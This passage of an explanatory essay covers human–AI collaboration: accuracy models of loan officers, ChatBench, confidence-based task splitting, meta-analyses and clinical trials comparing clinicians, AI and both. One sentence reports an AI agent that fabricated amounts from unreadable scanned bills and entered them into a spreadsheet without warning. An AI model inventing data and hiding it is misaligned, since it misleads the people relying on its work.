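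When the AI is as capable as she is and half its evidence is new to her, they do better together than either does alone. Double-counting the evidence they share makes her overconfident, but she still makes the same choices as the ideal person would, because giving the two totals equal weight is right when both parties are equally capable.

The case for automation is clearest with the strongest AI, which is at 1.8, above the upper threshold of 1.62 for this overlap. Alone, it would reach 82.9% accuracy, about seven fewer mistakes per thousand than the officer makes with its advice (82.2%). Her managers may still be delighted with the co-pilot, because she reaches only 76.0% without it. The AI has nine-tenths of her information (half of 1.8 is 0.9), so she should give its total five times the weight of her own. She gives them equal weight, which makes her decisions less accurate than the AI's.

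If she trusted the weak AI less and gave its evidence half weight, she would drop only to 75.9%. Doing the same with the strong AI would lower her from 82.2% to 81.0%, and the AI alone would beat her at any capability of 1.41 or above. Telling every employee to trust AI, or every employee to be sceptical of it, will therefore be wrong in some cases in any organisation that uses several systems.

In an earlier paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Amin, Bennouna and colleagues argued that as AI improves, automation must eventually become the better choice if people's use of AI doesn't improve too. They split the effect of advice into the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge and a penalty for using the advice badly. If an AI improves by picking up more of a fixed stock of evidence, the share of its knowledge that the person already has stays roughly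 constant. A loan officer who knows half of what there is to know about small-business lending will, on average, already know half of whatever the AI knows. As the AI's capability rises and this overlap stays the same, the AI eventually crosses the upper threshold.

A developer can delay this by training the AI to find what officers tend to miss. The overlap then falls, and the officer with AI stays ahead for longer, even if the AI is no more accurate on its own.

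### The test on ChatBench

Kong and colleagues tested the model on *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a collection of 7,336 conversations in which people tried to answer exam questions with a chatbot's help. The 396 questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Chang and colleagues found that an AI's accuracy alone did not predict how accurate people would be when using it, so a benchmark ranking is a poor basis for choosing an AI to assist people.

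Kong and colleagues used the trials in which workers first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw the AI's response and gave a final answer. This left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. The workers got 61.2% right unaided and 82.4% with AI, a human augmentation of about 21 points.

The synergy was much less impressive. GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, against 85.1% for the workers who used it, so they lost 3.3 points of what the AI could have given them. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, workers scored 79.5% and the AI alone 78.7%, too close to separate. (Pooled results from other experiments also find that people with AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone.)

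The workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight. When GPT-4o disagreed with their first answer, they switched to its answer about 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was likelier to be right, based on the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o's own score.

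These results support the conclusion that a person can make a strong AI's decisions worse, but they are weak evidence that double-counting is the cause. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, far below the level at which double-counting makes advice harmful, and the data ruled out the possibility that workers ignored overlap completely. The workers gave good advice too little weight, and by the model's formulas that alone can make the decisions worse. Someone who gives the AI's evidence 0.285 of its proper weight (the estimate for these workers) will be less accurate with its advice than the AI is alone once the AI is about 2.3 times as capable as she is, even with no overlap. If she is right 76% of the time by herself, that means any AI that is right more than about 86% of the time.

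The results with Llama give some support for keeping a human decider. The simulated rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers, apparently because the workers could read the AI's reasoning and judge it, while the rule used only two numbers. With a weaker AI, that judgement helped more than getting the weights right.

It is unclear how far these results apply to a bank in late 2026. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b are old models, and the participants were paid online workers answering questions outside their jobs. Newer models would probably score higher alone, but people might not follow them more often. Exam questions also give all the relevant facts. Nobody answering them can know about the roadworks, so the experiment leaves out one of the main reasons for having a loan officer. Kong and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to medicine or hiring, where a mistaken recommendation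 to automate could do harm.

### Where the argument stops

A person who combined the evidence ideally would never be less accurate than the AI, because she could always ignore her own evidence and follow the AI's advice. The argument for automation therefore depends on how people use AI now, which an employer may be able to change. For instance, the bank could mark which facts the AI has already taken into account, so that the officer knows the recommendation already reflects the café's loss.

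In some jobs, combining human and AI judgement well could bring a large gain. Amin and colleagues give the example of a doctor and an AI assessing a patient for a rare disease. The doctor's bedside observations and the AI's patterns from past records may each be too weak to justify starting treatment, but together they would be enough.

At the loan desk, however, perfect combination with the strong AI raises accuracy only from 82.9% to 83.0%, or about one fewer mistake per thousand applications. At 80 minutes per application, the officers would spend more than 1,300 hours to prevent that one mistake. Even with the equally capable AI, which the officer improves on by more than three points, preventing each mistake takes about 40 hours of her work, or about $1,800 at $45 an hour. A bank might pay that to avoid a bad business loan. For smaller decisions, it may be sensible to let the AI decide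 alone, even when people with AI would make fewer errors.

Counting errors isn't enough to decide whether the AI should work alone. Kong and colleagues' thresholds treat every mistake as equally bad, but a bank may lose $20,000 on a bad loan and only $2,000 in profit by turning away a good customer. Suppose the AI alone makes 171 mistakes per thousand applications, 100 of them bad loans, while officers with AI make 178 mistakes, 80 of them bad loans. The AI's mistakes cost $2.14 million and the officers' cost $1.80 million, so the officers save the bank about $350,000, before their wages, despite making more mistakes. If the two costs were swapped, the case for the AI would be stronger than its accuracy suggests.

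The formulas also treat capability as fixed, but the bank can only estimate it from past cases. If interest rates jump and the AI's patterns no longer hold, its capability might fall from 1.8 to 1.2 while the officer, who talks to the businesses, stays at 1. At an overlap of 0.5, the AI alone would then be right 78.1% of the time and the officer with AI 80.1%. The bank would now do better with its officers involved, but if it had dismissed them two years earlier, it might not notice the drop until loans began to fail.

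Accuracy also does not settle who is accountable for the 171 applications in every thousand that the AI would still decide wrongly. The bank could let anyone the AI turns down appeal to a person, who would decide the case afresh from the accounts. That would make a person accountable without requiring an officer to decide every case.

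## The case for dividing the work between people and AI

A bank that lets rejected applicants appeal to a person already divides the work, since the AI settles most applications and people settle the disputed ones. Some researchers think organisations should normally divide work between AI and people rather than choose augmentation or automation for a whole job, because most jobs include some cases and steps that suit AI and others that suit people. The bank could divide its lending by case, with the AI deciding on businesses that have years of clean accounts and officers deciding on the rest. It could also divide each application by step, with the AI extracting the figures from the accounts and an officer judging what they mean.

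### One worker's automation, another's augmentation

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *Do we want less automation?*, object that automation and augmentation aren't opposites, because automating some tasks can augment the people who do other tasks. For instance, navigation apps made London cab drivers' knowledge unnecessary, but they augmented people who could drive but didn't know the city, allowing them to compete with the cab drivers. In *The Turing Transformation*, also from 2023, they write that "one person's automation can be another's augmentation". They think a technology's effect on inequality depends more on whose tasks it automates than on whether it automates any.

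This is awkward for Brynjolfsson, who wants firms to aim for augmentation. At the bank, an AI that writes assessments takes over the analysts' work, but it may also let branch staff with no accounting training serve business customers for the first time. Managers could truthfully describe the system to the analysts as automation and to the branch staff as augmentation. The objection has less force when the labels describe a single decision, because either an officer or the AI decides whether the café gets its loan, regardless of how the system affects anyone's career.

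### Sorting cases by the AI's confidence

An organisation that divides work by case needs a rule for sorting the cases. The usual proposal is that the AI decides the cases where it is confident and passes the rest to a person. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study of radiologists by Nikhil Agarwal and three colleagues. The study found that the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight and ignored its overlap with their own, two mistakes that also appear in Kong and colleagues' model. The researchers concluded that, unless those mistakes could be corrected, it was best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI.

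Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out such a division and then tested it on fact-checking. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that a statement drawn from Wikipedia was true. In July 2024, 1,501 people each saw these estimates for 30 statements and judged whether each statement was true. They could search the web and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

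The sorting rule gives each decision either to the AI or to people who see the AI's estimate, whichever is more accurate. If the AI's probabilities are reliable, following it when it rates a statement 90% likely to be true gives the right answer 90% of the time, so the AI should decide if people who see that estimate do worse. At 50%, following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, whereas the participants got 62% of such statements right. The two accuracy rates were equal at estimates of 33% and 69%, so the best policy was for the AI to decide below 33% and above 69%, and for people to decide in between.

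In September 2024, 2,000 new participants tried this policy and four others:

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People who see one of only three AI ratings | 72.5% |
| AI alone | about 73.3% |
| Split by confidence, people don't see the AI's probability | 74.7% |
| Split by confidence, people see it | 74.9% |

Dividing the work beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points and people with AI by 2.6. It also cut the human time per statement, averaged over all statements, from about 45 seconds to 20. Nearly all the gain came from sorting the cases between people and the AI. Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its view of the remaining ones made no detectable difference.

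People did badly on cases where the AI was confident, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false in the first round, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%, though Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this did little harm to accuracy.

The advantage of splitting the work may not last. An August 2026 version of the paper estimates that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the AI would still pass a substantial, though much smaller, share of statements to people, but the split would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This estimate is calculated from the 2024 participants' behaviour, not from a new experiment. Also, people fact-checking against Wikipedia know little that a good AI can't find out. A loan officer who knows about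 the roadworks, however, has something to add even when the AI is excellent, provided the AI escalates the café's application. It may not, because lacking that information can make it quite confident in a refusal.

### A thousand cases, and misplaced confidence

Suppose an insurer must decide 800 easy claims and 200 hard ones. The AI gets 2% of the easy claims wrong and a person gets 8% wrong, perhaps out of boredom. The AI gets 30% of the hard claims wrong and the person gets 15% wrong.

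| Who decides | Errors on 800 easy claims | Errors on 200 hard claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides all | 64 | 30 | 94 |
| AI decides all | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| AI decides the easy claims, person the hard ones | 16 | 30 | 46 |
| Same, but the AI mistakes 100 hard claims for easy ones | 16 | 45 | 61 |
| Same, and most of the AI's hard errors are among those 100 | 16 | 65 | 81 |

With perfect sorting, the insurer makes fewer than half as many errors as the person alone, and she reads only 200 claims. Here, though, the AI does the sorting. Alibaba has tried assigning some customer-service chats to an AI and others to its staff.

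If the AI is confident about 100 of the hard claims and errs in its usual 30% of them, the total rises to 61, which is still better than either party alone. But an AI may be most confident about its worst mistakes. In the last row, the AI errs in 50 of the 100 hard claims it keeps and would have erred in only 10 of the 100 it passes on. The person makes 15 errors on those, five more than the AI would have made, so the insurer would have done better to let the AI decide everything.

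Mistakes in the other direction do less harm. If the AI passes on 100 easy claims that it should have kept, the person makes eight errors instead of two. An insurer that is unsure of the AI's confidence should therefore set the threshold high and accept that people will read some claims unnecessarily.

An organisation can also correct the model's confidence scores. Agarwal and colleagues sorted statements into 200 groups by GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true, then replaced that estimate with the share of statements in the group that were actually true. The insurer could do this with old claims and repeat it as conditions slowly change. This is harder for a bank, because loans take years to fail and it never finds out whether the businesses it rejected would have repaid. Last year's corrections also won't help much in the month after interest rates jump.

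Random checks on the claims the AI keeps would reveal the problem in the last row. A sample of 200 should contain about four errors if the sorting works and about 15 if it doesn't. But a person errs in 8% of easy claims, so one checker would add roughly 16 mistaken verdicts. The insurer therefore needs to review a claim more carefully whenever the checker and the AI disagree.

The example also assumes that the person still gets 85% of hard claims right when she handles only hard claims all day. The insurer would have to measure her accuracy after the change.

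### Handing over steps instead of whole tasks

When work is sorted by case, either a person or an AI decides each case. But many tasks, such as preparing a sales report, are one large case with a dozen steps. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded the screens, clicks and keystrokes of 48 freelancers doing such tasks. Three freelancers did each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, using whatever tools they liked. Four AI agent set-ups did the same tasks.

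Freelancers who used AI for particular steps, such as asking ChatGPT for design ideas, worked 24.3% faster than those who used no AI. Those who handed the whole task to AI worked 17.7% slower, because their work shifted from building to reviewing and debugging the AI's output, which often took longer than doing the task by hand. Using AI for particular steps barely changed how people worked. Their workflows matched those of unaided freelancers by 76.8%, compared with an 84.0% match among the unaided freelancers themselves. The match fell to 40.3% for those who handed over the whole task.

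Wang and colleagues offer a second explanation for the slowdown: less expert freelancers, who might have been slow anyway, were more likely to hand over everything. Only about a quarter of the human workflows used AI, and a quarter of those used it for whole tasks, so the slowdown figure is based on roughly three people. The exact percentage means very little, but the recordings do show how they spent their time.

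A finished task can also be hard to check. One agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without warning. Someone who saw only the spreadsheet would have to go back to the bills to find out. If a person had read the bills and given the agent the amounts, it would not have needed to invent any. Small error rates also build up over a long task. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, independently, completes only about 60% of tasks without an error (0.95¹⁰). The more proficient freelancers frequently checked their intermediate results for much the same reason.

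In one trial, a person and an AI agent divided a data analysis that the agent had failed on its own because it couldn't find the right files. The person collected the files, and the agent then finished the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone. There is also tentative evidence from pooled experiments that dividing a task in advance works better than having AI advise a person on all of it, though few experiments have tested this.

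Wang and colleagues suggest giving agents the steps that a program can carry out reliably, such as cleaning a spreadsheet, and leaving people the steps that depend on vision. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, so their list of steps is out of date. An organisation would have to reassess this division of work every few months, using its own tasks.

### Who does what at Google DeepMind

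Google DeepMind divides its programming between people and AI. By October 2026 AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported that month in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...". A change counted as autonomous only if it took fewer than three human instructions. The 88% is therefore a poor measure of how much of the work people did, because it includes both changes that a person largely rewrote and changes for which a person gave only three instructions.

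Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI had automated some parts of the lab's AI research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end. That would be expected if the remaining human steps take up most of the time, as they do at the loan desk. The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two accounts are slightly in tension, but AI could contribute a great deal to the research even if people still take part in most changes.

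The division of work is shifting quickly. AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025, and the share has since reached 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Developers still review the AI-generated code.

### Why the last few per cent may not be worth buying

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that a cost-conscious firm should often stop at dividing work between people and AI rather than go on to automate all of it. An AI model improves with more data, more training and greater size, but each improvement costs more than the one before. Each also saves less labour, because less work is left to automate. A firm should stop paying for accuracy when the next improvement costs more than the wages it saves, and leave the remaining work to people.

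Suppose the bank spends $500,000 a year on officers' time, and that halving the work left to them multiplies the yearly cost of the AI by 2.5:

| Share of work done by AI | Cost of AI | Cost of officers | Total | Total if ten banks share the AI's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 80% | $20,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 | $102,000 |
| 90% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $55,000 |
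| 95% | $125,000 | $25,000 | $150,000 | $37,500 |
| 97.5% | $312,500 | $12,500 | $325,000 | $43,750 |

A bank on its own should stop at 90%, because going to 95% would save $25,000 in wages but cost another $75,000. If ten banks share the system, each should go to 95%, and with a hundred banks even 97.5% would be too low.

Li and colleagues estimated the costs of automating tasks with computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They covered 420 tasks in 263 occupations and surveyed 3,778 experts on how accurately each task had to be done. To estimate the labour saved, they measured how much uncertainty the AI's answer leaves for a person to resolve, and assumed that the time that person needs falls as the uncertainty does. When each firm pays for its own system, automation is worth the cost for about 11% of the wages spent on these tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial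 automation. That percentage rises sharply when firms across the economy share a system, and firms that adopt it typically automate most of the task.

Researchers expect the same reasoning to hold for language models, whose accuracy also gets more expensive as it rises, but this is untested. The shared case looks closer to how firms buy generative AI.

A bank that rents a general-purpose model pays a small fraction of what the model cost to develop. But it must cover the full cost of connecting the model to its records, testing it on its own loans and writing instructions for unusual businesses. Those costs may well also rise steeply as the bank automates the last parts of the work, but Li and colleagues did not estimate them. Their case for a lasting division of work between people and AI is therefore stronger for a factory that trains its own inspection camera than for a bank that rents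 a widely shared model.

### Three tests for handing work over

Accuracy and cost don't settle which work to hand over, because some errors are much easier to live with than others. Wu and colleagues propose three tests:

- Verifiability: can a qualified person inspect the output and see that it is wrong?
- Reversibility: can someone correct the error before it does serious harm?
- Stakes: what follows if the decision is wrong, late or hard to contest?

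The claim for the cracked kettle passes all three. A worker can compare the photograph with the order, the shop can pay a wrongly refused customer later, and only $60 is at stake. The café's loan does worse. An officer can check the AI's figures against the accounts, but the bank can't easily recover money the café has spent, and a café it wrongly turns down in March may have closed by June. The bank could reasonably let the AI extract the figures and leave the decision to the officer.

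The tests depend on one another. The shop can reverse a wrong refusal only if somebody notices it, and many customers won't bother to complain about a kettle. An organisation can also change the answers to the tests by changing where one step ends and the next begins. If an agent drafts an email but doesn't send it, for example, it has done nothing irreversible.

Managers already seem to distinguish between work that suits AI and work that suits people. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Each manager read, at random, either that the work was standardised or that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. Those who read the second description were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also rated human oversight as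 more important, but by only 0.15 points. The scenario was hypothetical, and managers with a real budget might choose differently.

High stakes are a poor reason to keep a person in charge of a decision if the person makes more serious errors than the AI would. Wu and colleagues would still keep people in charge of decisions that set goals, interpret ambiguous evidence or have serious consequences, and would give AI agents work that is easy to check and undo. In their example of a social survey, researchers decide the survey's purpose, write the main questions and decide how to interpret the answers. An AI interviewer rewords questions, asks follow-ups within limits the researchers approved, and makes a first attempt at sorting the responses.

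Even a slight rewording of a question by the AI may change the answer. A researcher who sees only the sorted responses can't tell whether that happened, so her approval of the results would offer little assurance. Wu and colleagues therefore want researchers to keep and read a record of the questions the AI actually asked each respondent.

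## Whether people with AI make fewer errors than AI alone

Passing hard cases to a person reduces errors only if that person handles them better than the AI would. Across hundreds of experiments, people with AI did better on average than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse on average than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

### Two syntheses of the experiments

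*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) synthesises 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that measured how well people, an AI, and people with the AI performed the same task. The experiments, drawn from a search of 5,126 papers, were published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the AI systems were not generative. In more than 95% of the set-ups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the synthesis mainly tests the augmented-intelligence model.

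The same three researchers then studied generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find studies, read them and extract the results, and to add new studies as they appear. By 26 October 2026 the agents had screened 15,495 records and kept 420 papers, with 1,955 comparisons between people with AI and people alone.

Both syntheses use a measure called Hedges' g to combine test scores, error counts and completion times. It is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread around the average. The result is then reduced slightly, because it tends to be too large in small experiments. Suppose the online shop's workers get 70 of 100 refund claims right on average, with a standard deviation of ten claims. A g of 0.5 would mean five more correct claims. By convention,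 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Synthesis | Human augmentation (95% confidence interval) | Synergy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, mostly older kinds of AI | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| 2026, generative AI | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

At the shop, the newer figures would mean that workers with AI get about five more claims right than workers alone, but three or four fewer than either the workers alone or the AI alone, whichever does better. The two syntheses share almost no studies, so the second is a check on the first, although the same team designed both.

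The synergy figure for generative AI is based on much less evidence than the figure for human augmentation. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, from 54 of 451 experiments, included the AI alone. Those experiments may be unusual. For instance, researchers may be more likely to test an AI alone when they expect it to do well. Without eight outlying experiments, the synergy figure is closer to zero, at −0.20, but still clearly negative. The gain over people alone may be somewhat overstated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, a pattern that can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

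Results also vary widely. In both parts of AutoAnalysis, about 93% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments and outcomes, and the rest is sampling error. The average of −0.35 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular loan desk or call centre.

Part of the variation comes from combining different measures of performance. The pooled effect size (g) counts a shorter completion time as an improvement in the same way as a more accurate answer, which can hide a trade-off between the two. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case, and a hospital would need to know both figures.

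The agents may also have misread some papers. GPT-6 Astra extracted the results, and Claude Fable 5.1 checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Claude agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage themselves. These checks would probably have caught careless extraction, but they might have missed a mistake that both models tend to make. A bigger concern for a firm choosing a system today is that the synthesis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which mostly tested outdated models.

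### What a before-and-after comparison leaves out

Both results can be true because human augmentation and synergy use different baselines. A manager at the shop who compares the months before and after the co-pilot was introduced can see the ten extra correct claims, but not that the AI alone would have got another five right.

She could find out by running the AI alone on the same claims and marking its answers the same way. The AI must see only the information it would have without the workers. If a worker phoned the customer and typed up what the customer said, an AI that reads those notes gets credit for information the worker gathered.

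An organisation can skip this test where, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

### Fake hotel reviews and photographs of birds

One experiment in the 2024 synthesis shows how much the result can depend on the task. The researchers used the same participant pool and interface for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs. The AI was right 73% of the time on both of these tasks.

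| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Human augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

Human augmentation, the improvement people get from working with AI instead of alone, was greater for the reviews. But a travel site that wanted the fewest errors should have let the AI judge the reviews alone. A birdwatching site with the same goal should have had its people work with the AI.

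Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it, though the experiment didn't test this. By a rough calculation, someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the AI would have scored 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds, if people's mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's. The participants came close to that on the birds but fell far short on the reviews. Giving a strong AI's evidence too little weight, as the people in Kong and colleagues' study did, would produce a similar shortfall.

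*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also found that people could improve on the AI's accuracy but usually didn't. It used 3,957 items from eight datasets of tasks relevant to AI safety. The AI alone was right on 65.3% of the items. Committees of people working without AI were right on another 12.7%, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored 78.0%. None of the methods tested achieved this gain consistently. People who had AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors, and dividing items between people and AI improved accuracy on some tasks but not others.

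The 78.0% is a generous upper limit because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss would give the right answer to about half of the questions an AI got wrong, but nobody could use the coin to improve the AI's answers.

### What goes with a good result

Both syntheses include exploratory analyses of which features of experiments were associated with better results. Experiments that differ in one feature usually differ in others too, and AutoAnalysis did not correct for testing many features. The patterns can help a firm decide what to try first, but they don't show that changing a feature would change the result.

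In the 2024 synthesis, the results depended heavily on whether people or AI performed better alone. When people were better, people with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone by a g of 0.46. When AI was better, people with AI did worse than AI alone by 0.54, but still better than people alone by 0.74. The bird and hotel review examples fit this pattern.

The newer studies support only half of this finding. People with AI again did much better than people alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, but not when the person was. When the person is stronger, outperforming the person alone is the same as outperforming both, so the studies of generative AI don't clearly confirm that a strong person with a weaker AI will do so. People also may not stay stronger than AI at a given task for long. An AI that identified 95% of the birds correctly would leave much less to add for people who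 now score 90% with a weaker AI's help.

The 2024 synthesis also found better results when people were creating something, such as a text or image, than when they were choosing between fixed options. Synergy averaged −0.27 for decisions and +0.19 for creation. The figure for creation comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance (its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48), but the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need a person's ideas or knowledge with routine parts that AI can fill in. When a person and AI make the same decision, one of the two judgements is largely redundant.

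Another explanation is that results differ by type of task because the AI's advantage over people also differs. In the newer studies, generative AI alone clearly outperformed people at making decisions, while the two were closer at creating content. When the AI's lead is smaller, involving people has less room to worsen the results.

Dividing the work between people and AI looks promising in both syntheses. In 2024 only three experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to each in advance. Their average synergy was +0.22, but the interval (−0.42 to 0.87) was too wide to show whether dividing the work helps or hurts. AutoAnalysis found that some division of labour was associated with greater human augmentation and greater synergy. The result for synergy is weaker. If division of labour made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in about one in 30 such tests.

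The evidence on explanations conflicts. In 2024, neither explaining the AI's advice nor stating its confidence made a detectable difference, but in the newer studies, explanations were associated with greater human augmentation. The form of the explanation may matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology experiment, neither physicians who saw the model's standard output nor those who saw a list of possible diagnoses did detectably better than physicians without AI, but the format of the advice had a large effect overall.

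### Whether people get a chance to learn

Explanations might also fail because people in experiments rarely find out whether the explained answer was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 synthesis. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. A participant could accept the AI's persuasive reasons for calling reviews fake 30 times and never learn that it was often wrong about short reviews.

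Only ten of the 74 studies gave such feedback in any of their conditions. Their results were better:

| Average synergy (g) | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its advice | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Of these four averages, only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero, and the +0.30 comes from just 24 comparisons. The difference between having and not having feedback is more interesting, especially when the AI also gave explanations. In that case it was 0.60 (interval from 0 to 0.94). No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference. Berger and colleagues accounted for the other features one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same.

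This argument weakens the case for automation, because some of the losses in the syntheses may come from testing people who were new to the AI. An employee who has used the same system for a year might do better, though how much better depends on what she has learned. In three studies with detailed records, people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. That reduces the loss, but a worker who always copies the AI can only match it, and to beat it she has to learn which cases it gets wrong.

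Many jobs, including loan officers' jobs, don't provide that sort of feedback promptly. A bank could let its loan officers practise on old loans by showing them the AI's assessment, asking for their decision and then revealing whether the borrower repaid. This would be fairly cheap, but it couldn't teach them much about the kinds of applicants the bank has always turned away.

### Doctors with AI, and AI by itself

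Researchers have studied this question most in medicine, partly because they can give doctors and an AI the same written case and have specialists mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through such cases with their usual reference sources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why the physicians gained so little.

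Later trials gave doctors more help in using the AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused Goh's cases and scoring with 70 physicians in the winter of 2024–25. They set up GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the physician's, list where the two disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 58 physicians in Pakistan 20 hours of training, then let some of them use GPT-4o.

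Two studies used newer models and difficult specialist cases. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) randomised 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists, to diagnose cases with or without a suggestion from GPT-5. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnose 40 cases before and after seeing Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers.

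| Study | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (score) | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Qazi and colleagues (score) | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (right diagnosis in top three) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Li and colleagues, intermediate doctors (right diagnosis) | 42.2% | 68.8% | 90% |
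| Li and colleagues, senior doctors (right diagnosis) | 58.7% | 83.3% | 90% |

In every row, clinicians with AI scored below the AI alone, although in Everett's trial the gap could be due to chance. In that trial, physicians with AI scored 82% if they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and 85% if they gave it afterwards. This difference could also be due to chance.

Everett's and Goh's trials used the same cases, and GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both. Comparing them suggests that a better way of working with the AI can close much of the gap between physicians who use it and the AI alone. But experience may explain some of the improvement, since about a third of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

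When the physician answered first, the AI often repeated her diagnoses, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to ignore her answers when making its own analysis. In a sample of these cases, all three of her diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that repeats the physician's ideas is less useful as a second opinion, and she may mistake its agreement for independent confirmation.

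In the kidney trial, clinicians with AI made far more errors by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Unaided clinicians failed to include the right diagnosis in 63% of cases, clinicians with AI in 43%, and GPT-5 alone in 23%. On 178 occasions a clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the clinician corrected the answer only 85 times. Only one of 69 correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion.

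The gains may be smaller than they first appear. Clinicians in the kidney trial's AI group got only 25.4% right before they saw the AI's suggestion, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. They may have put less effort into a first answer that they knew they could change. The fair comparison is therefore between the two groups, which gives a gain of about 20 points, rather than the 32-point gain within the AI group. The orthopaedic study had no separate control group, and its doctors saw the same cases twice in a day, so a second look may account for part of their improvement.

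The gap between doctors and AI can be even larger when they have to get several decisions right in a row. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested their own system, which combines the reasoning of several language models, against 23 physicians on 1,287 cases. The system alone got the whole sequence right, from first screening to prognosis, in 21.3% of cases. Physicians using the system did so less than half as often, in 10.0% of cases, and unaided physicians in 0.8%.

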